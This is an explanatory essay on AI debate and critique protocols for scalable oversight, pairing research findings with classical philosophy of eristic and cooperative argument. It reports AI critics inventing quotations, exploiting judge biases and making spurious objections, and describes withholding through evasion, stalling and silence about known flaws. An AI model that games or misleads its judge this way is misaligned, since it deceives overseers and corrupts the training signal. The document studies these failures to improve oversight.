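# Refusal and Gaming by Models in AI Debate and Critique Protocols

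## What are debate and critique protocols, and how can a participant spoil them?

Debate and critique protocols are ways to supervise an AI model using objections from another model. In a *debate*, two models argue against each other before a judge, whose verdict sets the reward each receives in training. In a *critique protocol*, one model (the *proposer*) offers an answer and another (the *critic*) points out its flaws to the judge. The two overlap, since a critic whose reward rises when the proposer's falls is also a debater. The judge may be a person or an AI model, and usually knows less than the participants or could not solve the problem alone.

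Debate and critique protocols belong to research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways to check systems whose work the checker could not reproduce. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches a model only to sound truthful. An opponent who points out the false parts might help, but that depends on how the participants behave. A participant may hold back what it knows or win by misleading the judge.

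### Why a weaker judge might be enough

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The paper starts with how hard different tasks are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others, such as a robot's backflip, without being able to perform them. Answers whose flaws are too subtle for the person to notice are harder to supervise. A second system could point out these flaws, but its objections may also be flawed, and so may the replies. Debate uses this regress by having the two sides keep objecting until the dispute comes down to a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

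In one of their examples, a debater, Alice, states how many primes there are among the first 1,048,576 numbers (2 to the power 20), which are too many for the judge to check. Alice must also state how many of the primes are in the lower half, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points out which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After twenty halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. Alice does best to give the true total at the start, because then Bob has no error to point out.

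The judge in this game sees only one path through a very large argument, but can trust it because a hostile opponent chose which path to follow. In complexity theory, a judge with limited (polynomial) time who checks a single model's answer can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can solve problems in PSPACE, the far larger class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy and do not expect practical training to achieve it.

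With human judges and real questions, the proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the hope is that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its strategy alone. In the proposal's own small test, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them and the liar had to commit to its false digit in advance. Theorists have since run into a serious obstacle, *obfuscated arguments*, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes as dishonest arguments that one side can produce efficiently and the other cannot efficiently refute.

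Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models. They regard alignment as a training-time problem, because it is hard to repair the incentives of a finished system. The debates supply the reward, and the model learns to give answers that hold up when an opponent challenges them. Once deployed, it can answer without an opponent or a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, follows this plan. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a companion post of the same title that they keep only the proposer's first response at deployment. Many experiments instead stage debates between finished models to check a particular answer. A bad argument that wins such a debate leads to one wrong verdict, but during training it also earns a reward, which makes the model more likely to argue that way again.

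### One exchange, step by step

Kenton and colleagues used competition mathematics, but an easier problem is enough to show the procedure. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5?

1. The proposer reasons in private and then writes out a solution. It finds 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, and answers 70.
2. The critic sees the problem and the written solution, also reasons in private, and objects: 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 are multiples of both, so the solution counts ten numbers twice.
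3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes on whether the final answer is right. Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge's vote eight times per exchange. Say that two votes accept 70 and six reject it.
4. The proposer earns *r*, the share of votes in its favour, here 2/8 or 0.25. The critic earns 1 − *r*, here 0.75.
5. Training makes the better-paid behaviour more likely next time.

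A longer version gives the proposer a rebuttal before the vote. In the DeepMind experiments, a single model played both roles under different prompts, and the judge was a smaller model that stayed fixed. The training reward never used the correct answer (here 60). The method is for tasks that have no answer key, so in their main experiments the researchers used theirs only for measurement.

The two rewards always add up to 1, which makes the game *constant-sum*. Irving and colleagues described a *zero-sum* game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The difference is cosmetic: subtract one half from each reward and the sum is zero, while every strategy keeps its rank. (Kenton and colleagues also deducted reward for overlong critiques and for bad formatting, outside this scheme.)

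More importantly, a vote earns the critic one eighth whether or not the judge was right to cast it. If the proposer had answered 60, a critic that confirmed this before a judge that agreed would earn nothing, while a critic that invented a flaw and swayed two of the eight votes would earn 0.25.

### Consultancy, assigned sides and chosen sides

To measure what an opponent adds, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. They assigned the consultant one of two answers to defend, and half the time it was wrong. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, with a dishonest expert and a judge who cannot check the truth directly. In their main experiments, people played all the roles, and the debaters and consultants argued about stories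 the judges had not read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has a similar structure, since a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. But the chatbot usually hasn't been told to defend a false answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also studied *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose.

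The same distinction applies to debate. A participant with an *assigned side* must defend the answer the experimenter gives it, while one with a *chosen side* decides for itself. Irving and colleagues wanted chosen sides so that nobody would have to lie, and they allowed both debaters to defend the same answer. Much of the later experimental work assigned sides instead, including the work of Michael and colleagues and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) said one reason to assign sides is that we can't assume a model, when asked which answer is correct, will name the one its evidence best supports. He compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

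Critique protocols tend to leave more to the participants. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the proposer writes its own answer and the critic decides whether to agree. The critic in the 2026 DeepMind study also has no assigned side under at least one of its prompts, but its reward comes only from votes against the proposer, so in practice the reward fixes its side.

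### Two families of failure

*Withholding* is any failure by a participant to contribute what it could. *Gaming* is winning through features of the format or weaknesses of the judge rather than the merits of the case. The counting problem can illustrate the main forms of both.

| Family | Form | In the counting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Open refusal | The critic declines to assess the solution. |
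| | Evasive answer | The critic remarks that "or" has several meanings and never states whether 70 is right. |
| | Stalling | The critic asks for one definition after another until the turns run out. |
| | Early concession | The proposer replies "I have checked this", and the critic drops a sound objection. |
| | Silence about a known flaw | The critic has found the double count but comments only on the layout. |
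| Gaming | Misleading argument | The proposer defends 70: every number on either list qualifies, so the two totals must add up. |
| | Shifting definitions | After the objection, the proposer claims that it was counting list entries, not numbers. |
| | Spurious critique | The proposer has answered 60, and the critic calls the solution worthless because it never proves that 50 of the numbers are even. |
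| | Appeal to the judge's biases | The critic writes at great length, in bold capitals, that the error is undeniable. |

Brown-Cohen and Kenton state that, even in theory, the verdict is an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. A model that withholds arguments violates this assumption. When a critic lets a wrong answer pass, the judge hears only one side, as in a consultancy, but doesn't know it. People also withhold information. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the judges' errors in their human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

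When a participant games the protocol, both sides may be trying their hardest, but lying is not harder than refuting the lie, at least with the judge in use. In one of the DeepMind runs, with a deliberately weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the proposer's solution. Cruder appeals can also work, because AI judges have biases unrelated to content. Khan and colleagues found that their judges favoured longer arguments and were sensitive to the order of the debaters, so they capped the length and ran each judgment twice with the order swapped. Human judges have biases too, and Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion.

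A participant can game a protocol without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how a judge interprets it, and that a protocol can ensure a correct verdict without controlling what else the transcript conveys.

Some moves are both refusal and gaming. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI staged debates between people over physics questions in late 2019. In the early free-form debates, a player with the wrong answer could try to win by withholding an answer to an awkward question, calling the question ambiguous and turning attention elsewhere.

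Researchers also disagree about how much a dishonest critic matters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. They would count the protocol as working correctly even if the critic lies, because deployment uses only the proposer's first answer. This seems right as long as the judge usually detects the lies. When it does not, the proposer loses reward for correct answers and starts to learn whatever protects it from that critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are unhappy with their critic's use of capitals and talk of catastrophic flaws, and they had to limit the length of its critiques to keep accuracy from collapsing.

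### Why the failures are hard to tell apart

If the proposer has answered 70 and the critic writes "I see no error", the critic may have missed the double count, or found it and kept quiet. If the proposer had answered 60, the same reply would have been honest and correct. An answer key can show that the critic wrongly confirmed an answer, but not why. Explaining that requires knowing what the critic can do when nothing discourages it from reporting errors. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic just for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. So the model could learn to spot such errors, but this cannot show that it had spotted a particular one and suppressed it.

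The critic's instructions also affect how much the judge can learn from what it says. Kenton and colleagues wrote two prompts. The first told the critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm a correct solution. The second told it never to suggest that a solution is correct, since it might have missed the mistake, and to direct the judge to the part that most needs checking. Under the second prompt, a critic that has found no mistake still writes something that reads like an objection, and the judge learns nothing from the lack of a confirmation. A confirmation under the first prompt could be informative, but the critic loses votes by giving one, and after training the critics behaved in the same adversarial way under both prompts.

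Harshness is no better a guide. A critic that writes "This solution is fatally flawed" is right if the answer is 70 and wrong if it is 60, but the wrong critique may be a mistake, since Elasky and colleagues note that critics can hallucinate problems. An accurate objection can also mislead. If the proposer reaches 60 but skips a step, a critic can truthfully point out the gap and still persuade the judge to reject a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped only where the judge treated the critique as a claim to verify and not as testimony. The judge can easily verify the objection in the counting problem, because 10 is clearly a multiple of both 2 and 5. But the judge needs a critic for hard problems, where it may be unable to verify the objection.

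Debate is also designed to allow some resignations and admissions of ignorance. Irving and colleagues expect a debater to resign once it predicts that no further statement would change the judge's mind. They also want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They consider this argument essential because debate would be useless if a debater could get away with pleading ignorance on any question.

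## How do philosophers tell cooperative argument from eristic argument?

Greek philosophers encountered both failures long before AI debate. They argued by question and answer in front of listeners, and some people became very good at winning regardless of the truth. In *eristic argument* (from *eris*, Greek for "strife"), a person aims to win or to appear to win. In *cooperative argument*, the parties aim to test or settle a claim together, even if one attacks it and the other defends it.

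### Plato: refuting every answer

In Plato's comic dialogue *Euthydemus*, the brothers Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, who used to teach fighting in armour, now claim to teach virtue faster than anyone else. To demonstrate, Euthydemus asks a youth called Cleinias whether the people who learn are the wise or the ignorant. Dionysodorus whispers to Socrates that Cleinias will lose whichever he answers. Cleinias says the wise. Euthydemus gets him to admit that pupils do not yet know what they are learning, so the learners must be ignorant. Dionysodorus then asks which boys learned the grammar-master's dictation, and Cleinias says the wise ones, which contradicts the conclusion Euthydemus has just led him to.

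Socrates explains that the brothers' trick is to switch between two senses of "to learn", which can mean acquiring knowledge one lacks or going over something with knowledge one already has. He says that someone who knew every trick of this kind would be no wiser and could only trip people up, like a person who pulls away a stool as a friend sits down.

Socrates then questions Cleinias himself, and the format hardly changes. He too asks short leading questions, and Cleinias mostly agrees. They reason that everyone wants to be happy, that wealth and health help only people who use them rightly, and that right use takes knowledge, so everyone should try to become wise. But Socrates notices on the way that he has counted good fortune twice, and says so. He also points out that they have not yet agreed whether wisdom can be taught. (When Cleinias says he thinks it can, Socrates is glad to skip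 the investigation, so he is not a perfect model either.)

The brothers don't correct themselves like this. Later in the *Euthydemus* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates complains that their argument keeps "knocking others down and then falling itself". They have asserted that nobody can make a mistake, which would leave them nobody to refute.

Benjamin Jowett, who translated the dialogue in the nineteenth century, thought Plato was caricaturing arguments that their real users probably put more subtly. The caricature is still useful because it makes one feature easy to see. The brothers would have refuted Cleinias whatever he said, so listeners learn nothing about his answer from the refutation. Similarly, a judge learns nothing about a solution from a critic that attacks right and wrong solutions in the same way.

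### Aristotle: teaching, contests and inquiry

Plato showed the difference by example, and his student Aristotle tried to define it. Aristotle's *Topics* is a handbook for the formal disputations of Plato's school, the Academy. *About Old and New Dialectic* (Krabbe and van Laar, 2007) reconstructs the procedure. An *answerer* chooses one of two contradictory propositions as a thesis. A *questioner* then tries to refute the answerer by getting them to admit premises from which the opposite follows.

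In the *Topics*, Aristotle says that how people should behave in this procedure depends on their purpose. Learners should always say what they think, because nobody is trying to teach them anything false. In a competition, the questioner should try by all means to appear to affect the answerer, and the answerer should try to appear unaffected. Aristotle found no established rules for people who argue to examine and inquire, so he proposed some. They mostly concern which premises an answerer should grant, which are roughly those more widely accepted than the conclusion they support.

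Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* sorts the arguments as well as the occasions. As Krabbe and van Laar report, it names four kinds:

- *didactic* arguments, which reason from the principles of a particular science
- *dialectical* arguments, which start from generally accepted opinions and reason to a contradiction of the thesis
- *examination* arguments, which test someone who claims knowledge, using opinions that this person holds
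- *contentious*, or eristic, arguments, which reason or seem to reason from opinions that only appear to be generally accepted

Aristotle also counts an argument as eristic if it starts from accepted opinions and its conclusion only seems to follow from them. The brothers' argument about learning is an example, because its steps do not connect once the two senses of "learning" are distinguished. They could have repaired the logic by first getting Cleinias to agree that every word has only one meaning. Krabbe and van Laar note that Aristotle would still call the repaired argument sophistical, even though its reasoning might be correct.

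An eristic argument can even reach a true conclusion. In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle discusses two failed attempts to construct a square with the same area as a circle. Hippocrates' attempt was mistaken but geometrical. Bryson's relied on principles that are not specific to geometry, and Aristotle says it would have been sophistical even if it had worked. Similarly, someone might use Zeno's argument that motion is impossible to deny that a walk after dinner is good for you. Aristotle says this is not a proper argument for a doctor, because Zeno's argument applies to everything. He compares this kind of reasoning to a foul in a race, where people resolved to win at any cost "snatch at everything".

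The contrast with Hippocrates helps judges. A geometer can use geometry to find the mistake in a bad geometrical proof. An all-purpose objection works on anyone who doesn't know what is possible in the field, and a debater can raise it against good and bad work alike.

Aristotle separates eristic from sophistry by motive. Contentious people want the victory itself, while sophists want a reputation for wisdom, from which they can make money. Both use the same arguments, and one argument can be eristic in one respect and sophistical in another. *Sophistry and apparent wisdom in Aristotle* (Campbell, 2025) argues against the common view that people who use sophistical refutations seek only to win. On Campbell's reading, sophists first entangle people in contradictions and then offer a controversial doctrine as the way out. This would make sophistry the more lasting problem, because sophists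 also want their listeners to believe something after the argument is over.

### The bad partner

In a later chapter of the *Topics*, Aristotle treats obstruction and trickery together. He first distinguishes criticising an argument from criticising the person who put it forward. A questioner may fail to build a correct argument because the answerer will not grant the steps it needs, and one side alone cannot do properly what depends on both. Aristotle then cites the general principle that "a man who hinders the common business is a bad partner", and says it applies in argument to questioners and answerers alike. Someone who asks contentious questions is a bad dialectician, and so is an answerer who will not grant the obvious answer or fails to understand the point of the question.

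In the terms used for AI protocols, contentious questioning is a form of gaming, and refusing to grant the obvious is a form of withholding. Aristotle treats both as one fault because he defines the fault by the damage it does to the shared work of questioner and answerer, which is to examine a thesis properly. Bad questions produce a refutation that is only apparent, while bad answers prevent a refutation that should have happened or make the questioner reach it by a worse route.

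The chapter makes an exception for "mere contestants", who have no common aim because they cannot both win. This problem need not arise in ordinary dialectic, where the two people have different jobs. Aristotle says earlier in the *Topics* that the questioner should bring out the most extravagant paradoxes that follow from the thesis, and the answerer should show that the thesis is to blame for them, not the way he defended it. Krabbe and van Laar observe that these roles are not really in opposition, so both people can do well. Two models in a debate protocol with constant-sum rewards cannot both do well, so by Aristotle's test they are mere contestants. Any common business would belong to the people who set up the debate and want to know the answer.

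If Aristotle is right about the single fault, three things follow for anyone who writes rules.

Whoever writes the rules of a debate has to state the participants' shared aim before calling any move obstruction. Refusing an obvious premise is a fault if the aim is to examine the thesis, but in a competition it may be the answerer's job.

Rules should also cover both false objections and silence. If a protocol punishes only false objections, a critic can avoid punishment by saying nothing, and the judge still goes without an examination of the argument.

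The result of an exchange is poor evidence about who argued well. Aristotle allows that an argument may be bad even when the questioner has done as well as anyone could with that answerer. He also holds the answerer responsible for refusing reasonable points and granting contradictory ones, or for granting the thing that was to be proved. A judge who scores only the finished argument would blame the questioner in these cases.

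Aristotle allows a cooperative partner to depart from ideal methods when the other side has abandoned them. If an answerer lies in wait for the questioner and becomes abusive, he says, it is sometimes necessary to attack the speaker rather than the position. Krabbe and van Laar conclude from this that modern theory needs models of how to act when the other party is not behaving rationally, as well as models of ideal discussion. This permission can be abused, however, because a participant who wants to attack an opponent personally can claim that the opponent did so first.

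Some of these faults are harder to detect than others. A reader can examine a contentious question in the transcript, but when an answerer misses the point of a question, the transcript alone may not show whether the answerer was obstructing or just slow. Aristotle's wording seems to cover both cases, because someone who fails to understand hinders the work just as much. Treating them alike makes sense when deciding whether to trust the exchange, but it would be harsh as a basis for blame.

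### Kinds of dialogue, and moving between them

Aristotle remarked that teaching, competition and inquiry have different aims. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe gave a modern version of this idea, distinguishing six main types of dialogue. Each type has a starting situation, aims for the individual participants and a goal for the exchange as a whole. The table follows the version in Walton's *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, which adds a seventh type, discovery, for cases where the question emerges only during the discussion.

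| Type | Starting situation | What each participant wants | Goal of the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflict of opinions | To persuade the other party | Resolve or clarify the issue |
| Inquiry | Need for proof | To find and verify evidence | Prove or disprove a hypothesis |
| Negotiation | Conflict of interests | To get what they most want | A settlement both can live with |
| Information-seeking | Need for information | To acquire or give information | Exchange information |
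| Deliberation | A practical choice | To co-ordinate goals and actions | Decide on the best available action |
| Eristic | Personal conflict | To hit out at the opponent | Reveal the deeper basis of the conflict |

Walton gives eristic dialogue a goal of its own because a quarrel can bring a buried antagonism into the open, where both people can acknowledge it. Even a quarrel takes some cooperation, since each side has to let the other have a turn. Walton and Krabbe also recognised a less emotional subtype, the *eristic discussion*, in which people compete to show who is cleverer at constructing persuasive and often tricky arguments. This subtype is the closer comparison for AI debaters, since they can learn tricks without being angry with each other.

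The same move can be acceptable in one type of dialogue and a fault in another. Krabbe and van Laar give the example of a threat, which may be appropriate in a negotiation and fallacious in a persuasion dialogue. According to Walton, participants in a deliberation must be willing to share their information and preferences, whereas people in a persuasion dialogue present only what helps their own thesis or hurts the other side's. It is therefore normal for a critic to keep quiet about a solution's strengths in a persuasion dialogue, but wrong in a deliberation.

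Participants often change from one type of dialogue to another. Walton calls this a *dialectical shift*, and it can be helpful. In his example, two agents are deliberating about how to hang a picture. They decide they need a hammer and a nail, and begin to negotiate over who will fetch which. Walton says this negotiation is *embedded* in the deliberation because it serves it. In another example, a union and an employer start out negotiating and end up attacking each other bitterly. This shift is *illicit* because the quarrel obstructs the settlement they came for, and may lead to a strike.

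Krabbe and van Laar draw from Walton's work three conditions for a dialogue shift that is more than a harmless interruption. The new dialogue must serve the goals of the old one, the speaker must make the change clear, and the other party must agree to it, at least implicitly. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1992) explains the fallacies of personal attack, slippery slope and loaded "many questions" as shifts from one type of dialogue to another.

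"Illicit shift" describes one problem in critique protocols rather well. Kenton and colleagues' "honest broker" prompt told the critic to conduct something like an inquiry, but the critic was rewarded for persuasion. If a judge reads the critique as a report of what the critic found, while the critic is arguing for one side, nobody has announced the shift to persuasion or agreed to it. Telling the judge that the critic is an advocate would meet the second condition, but it would not show that the advocacy helps the judge find the answer.

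Philosophers disagree about which standard applies after a shift from one type of dialogue to another. Walton judges later arguments by the type in which the participants began. Krabbe and van Laar think the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to find out, so the same move may be fallacious as negotiation and legitimate as persuasion. Their approach is more flexible, but it is less helpful to a participant who wants to know the rules in advance. An AI protocol can at least settle which standard applies by stating the dialogue type at the start.

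### Schopenhauer: arguing to be held right

Arthur Schopenhauer doubted that people keep to cooperative argument for long. His unfinished essay on *eristic dialectic*, written around 1830 and published after his death, is known in English as *The Art of Being Right*. It defines eristic dialectic as the art of disputing so that one is held to be right, whether or not one is. Schopenhauer thought that vanity makes people want to seem right to their listeners, and that if they were thoroughly honest they would care only about the truth, not whose opinion won. He compared a teacher of this art to a fencing master, who does not ask which duellist was right in the original quarrel.

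One of Schopenhauer's thirty-eight stratagems, *extension*, is to stretch the opponent's claim beyond its intended meaning, because a more general claim is open to more objections. The opponent can counter it by stating the point at issue precisely.

Another eristic trick is to raise an invalid objection in front of an audience that lacks the expertise to see the error. In Schopenhauer's example, a speaker says that mountains formed from molten rock while the sea covered them. The opponent replies that the sea would have boiled away, and the audience laughs. This one-sentence reply ignores the effect of pressure on the boiling point, but explaining that takes a much longer physics lesson, which the audience does not want. In an AI debate, a judge weaker than the debaters is in the same position as this audience.

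In a third stratagem, the arguer refuses to engage and ironically declares that the opponent's argument is beyond his poor understanding. He is both withholding a reply and gaming the debate, since his remark suggests to the listeners that the argument is nonsense. Schopenhauer warns that this works only if the audience respects the arguer more than it respects the opponent.

Schopenhauer also offered a partial defence of stubbornness. People usually enter a dispute believing what they say. When an opponent's argument seems to defeat them, they may give up, then realise afterwards that they were right and had not thought of the right reply in time. It therefore makes some sense to keep defending a position that looks lost. This is a fair argument against conceding too soon, as when a model drops a sound objection because the proposer sounded confident. The defence is much weaker once a participant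 knows that its position is false. It also assumes that holding on leads to a better reply, but many people who hold on just repeat themselves.

### Is it the motive, the moves or the effect?

The accounts so far use three criteria to tell cooperative argument from eristic argument, and none is enough alone. Schopenhauer judges by motive, as Aristotle does when he separates eristic from sophistry. In the theory of fallacies, the criterion is the moves an arguer makes, and in the principle of the bad partner, it is the effect on the shared work.

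Motive is the least useful criterion for a judge. Aristotle says that people with different motives use the same arguments, so the argument does not reveal the motive. A barrister who badly wants to win may argue impeccably, and a sincere believer may refuse to concede anything. With AI models, it is also unclear what counts as a motive. Motive does help predict behavior, because someone who wants to win and someone who wants the truth may argue identically until they run out of good arguments, and then differ.

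The moves are easier to inspect, and Aristotle gives a list of faults that makes no reference to anyone's intentions. An argument is open to criticism, he says in the chapter on the bad partner, if

1. no conclusion follows from the premises, most of which are also false or rejected
2. it proves something irrelevant to the original position
3. it needs additional premises that are weaker than the ones already used
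4. it contains premises that it does not need
5. its premises are less credible than the conclusion, or take more trouble to prove.

Aristotle also criticizes using a long chain of steps where a short one would do, because the length hides what the argument depends on. This criticism and the fifth fault both matter to a judge with little time. An objection can be true and still take more work to verify than the solution it attacks. But Aristotle also says that some subjects are harder than others, and that a person argues correctly by using premises as widely accepted as the subject allows. So a judge who rejected every long argument would reject some good ones.

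Lists of moves also fall short because the same move can appear in both kinds of argument, so we sometimes need to know what it was for. Socrates asks leading questions, as the brothers do. Aristotle permits reasoning from false premises in practice and examination, for instance when the questioner has to start from a false belief that someone holds more firmly than the truth.

Classifying arguments by their effect would mislabel some of them, because effects depend partly on luck. An eristic argument would count as cooperative if it happened to lead the judge to the right verdict, and an honest objection would count as eristic if the judge misunderstood it and was misled. Effect still seems closest to what matters, since a protocol exists to get questions answered.

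A better test, which combines effect with Plato's observation about Cleinias, is whether the participant would have argued differently if the facts had been different. The brothers' questions fail this test because they lead to a refutation whichever answer Cleinias gives. Unlike Socrates, people who run AI protocols can carry out the test by showing one critic many correct and incorrect solutions and checking whether its objections differ. If its objections are equally confident in both cases, the critic is arguing eristically in the sense that matters to the judge, whatever its motive.

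A debater with an assigned side needs a narrower test, because it is instructed to argue for its answer regardless. It can be judged on its individual points, by whether it withdraws claims that the other side has disproved and uses its words in the same sense throughout. Socrates does both more often than the brothers do. A debater could still pass while presenting only the facts that favour its side, which is one reason for having an opponent.

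### Can opponents cooperate?

Krabbe and van Laar think that persuasion, negotiation and eristic dialogues are competitive, but that each also has a common goal, which the competition can help reach. Dow (2021), in *Dialectic, Persuasion and Science in Aristotle*, makes a related claim about the Academy's contests. Aristotle recommends dialectic for training, for persuading ordinary people and for the sciences. Dow argues that all three uses involve the same skill, producing arguments that improve someone's understanding. Dow argues that the contests train this skill and that their value comes from the value of inquiry, and compares them to target practice for soldiers or catching practice for cricketers.

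The comparison with catching practice holds only if the contest rewards what is useful in inquiry. Catching practice is worth doing because the same things make a good catch in practice and in a match. If a contest gives points for something useless in inquiry, people who train hard will get better at the useless thing. Whether a particular AI debate meets this condition is an empirical question about its judge.

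In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), Catarina Dutilh Novaes treats a mathematical proof as a dialogue between a *prover* and a *sceptic*. The prover wants to establish that a conclusion follows from certain premises. The sceptic grants the premises for the sake of argument, but asks why each step holds and looks for counterexamples. The two are opponents in each single move, but they cooperate at a higher level because both want a proof that deserves to convince. Her account also explains why the steps of a proof have to be small and clear enough to satisfy a sceptic, and why a valid step is one to which no sceptic could find a counterexample.

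The sceptic can spoil this arrangement by letting a bad step through or by never being satisfied. Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) illustrates the second failure. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but asks Achilles to write down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows from them. Once Achilles has done so, the Tortoise asks for another premise saying that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set, and so on without end. The Tortoise is stalling, like Aristotle's bad answerer, and Achilles never reaches the conclusion.

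AI debate has the same opposed roles as Dutilh Novaes's proof dialogues but changes two conditions her account relies on. First, her sceptic is the person who has to be convinced and can follow the proof, whereas participants in a debate protocol address a third party who may not be able to follow. Second, her sceptic has no reason to reject a good proof, but a critic whose reward comes only from votes against the proposer does. The proof dialogue therefore shows that opposition and cooperation are compatible, but not that any particular debate is cooperative.

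Some philosophers think opposition is a poor model for reasoning. In *A Paradigm of Philosophy: The Adversary Method* (1983), Janice Moulton criticised the assumption that the best or only way to evaluate a philosophical position is to expose it to the strongest attack. She argued that people confuse aggression with competence, which particularly harms women because others tend to resent aggressive behaviour in them. She also argued that counterexamples can eliminate a position but do not construct a better one, and that concentrating on what an opponent would dispute draws attention away from questions nobody in the dispute has raised.

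Trudy Govier replied in *The Philosophy of Argument* (1999) by separating two kinds of adversariality. *Minimal* adversariality comes with having an opinion: if I think a claim is true, I think people who deny it are mistaken, and to that extent arguing for it means arguing against them. *Ancillary* adversariality is the hostility, name-calling and wish to humiliate that often accompany argument. Govier accepted much of the criticism of the ancillary kind and said that people can argue without it. In a 2010 paper, Phyllis Rooney objected that Govier conceded too much by accepting even the minimal kind, because thinking that someone's belief is false does not make that person an opponent, and two people may be glad to find out together which of them is mistaken.

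Rooney seems right about people who can change their minds without penalty. Govier's distinction is still useful for AI protocols, where requiring politeness would be easy but would remove little of the problem. A polite critic can still gain from every vote against a correct solution. The rewards add a third kind of opposition, between the participants' interests, which comes from neither their disagreement nor their tone. Moulton's point about construction also applies. A critic that has shown why 70 is wrong has not yet found 60, and a protocol that rewards only successful attacks gives it no reason to look.

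## When may someone in an argument rightly refuse to answer or stop?

In Plato's *Euthydemus*, the brothers refute Cleinias because he answers every question they ask. He would have done better to refuse until they said which sense of "to learn" they meant. But Aristotle calls someone who hinders the shared work of an argument a bad partner, and refusing to answer is one way to hinder it. Theories of argument therefore need rules for when someone must answer.

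### Aristotle's answerer

In the disputations of the *Topics*, the answerer must say yes or no to a clear and simple question, but Aristotle makes exceptions for unclear ones. An answerer who does not understand a question may always say so, and should not hesitate, because people often get into difficulty by agreeing to something unclear. If he sees that the question is true in one sense and false in another, he should point this out at once, because if he waits, nobody can tell whether he noticed the ambiguity at the start. If he did miss it, he can still say later that he had a different sense in mind from the questioner's.

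Ambiguity doesn't justify refusing to judge a claim when the verdict is the same in every sense. In the counting problem, an evasive critic remarked that "or" has several meanings. If "divisible by 2 or by 5" includes the multiples of both, the right answer is 60, and if it excludes them, 50. The proposer's answer of 70 is wrong either way, so by the rule in the *Topics* the critic should simply say so.

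Aristotle is stricter in *On Sophistical Refutations*, where he argues that an ambiguous question is really several questions, and that giving them a single answer is "the death of discussion", even if the answer is true of them all. The stricter rule makes sense against a contentious questioner, who may later use a plain "yes" in a sense the answerer never intended. The critic can satisfy both rules by saying that 70 is wrong whether or not "or" includes the multiples of both numbers.

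Aristotle also noticed that people often see an ambiguity but keep quiet, because they face so many ambiguous questions that they fear looking obstructive. They then lose on a point they had not thought important. He tells them not to hesitate, since the rules of disputation allow them to draw distinctions. A protocol that penalised every request for clarification would encourage the same mistake.

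When a questioner proposes a general claim based on many particular cases the answerer has agreed to, Aristotle says the answerer should grant it or give a *negative instance*, a case where the claim fails. Someone who halts the argument without one "shows ill-temper", which he defines as answering in a way that wrecks the reasoning. Even a clever argument against the claim is not enough. Zeno's argument that nothing can move was hard to refute, but it gave nobody a reason to stop saying that things move.

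The questioner has duties too. Aristotle thinks it unfair to demand a counterexample before listing the cases that support the claim. If the answerer then gives a genuine counterexample, the questioner should withdraw the part of the claim it refutes and keep the rest. For example, a questioner claims that anyone who has lost their knowledge of a thing has forgotten it. The answerer objects that people can also lose their knowledge of a thing because the thing has changed, without forgetting anything. So the questioner limits the claim to things that have stayed the same. The refusal has improved the claim, and the answerer has no reason left to reject it. An objection that only plays on words does not count, such as answering the claim that nobody has a foot other than his own by saying that a cook may have one.

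Aristotle also advises answerers to explain their concessions and refusals. If a premise would defeat the thesis, the answerer should say so when granting it, so that the defeat is blamed on the thesis. If the premise is too absurd to grant, the answerer should admit that the questioner's conclusion would follow from it. A judge learns more from this admission than from a bare refusal, because only the premise is still in dispute.

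People who defend someone else's view should answer as that person would. Aristotle's example is someone defending Heraclitus's claim that good and evil are the same. This speaker must refuse to grant that opposites cannot belong to the same thing at the same time, although he believes it himself. A debater with an assigned side is in a similar position, and its refusals mislead nobody as long as the judge knows that the side was assigned.

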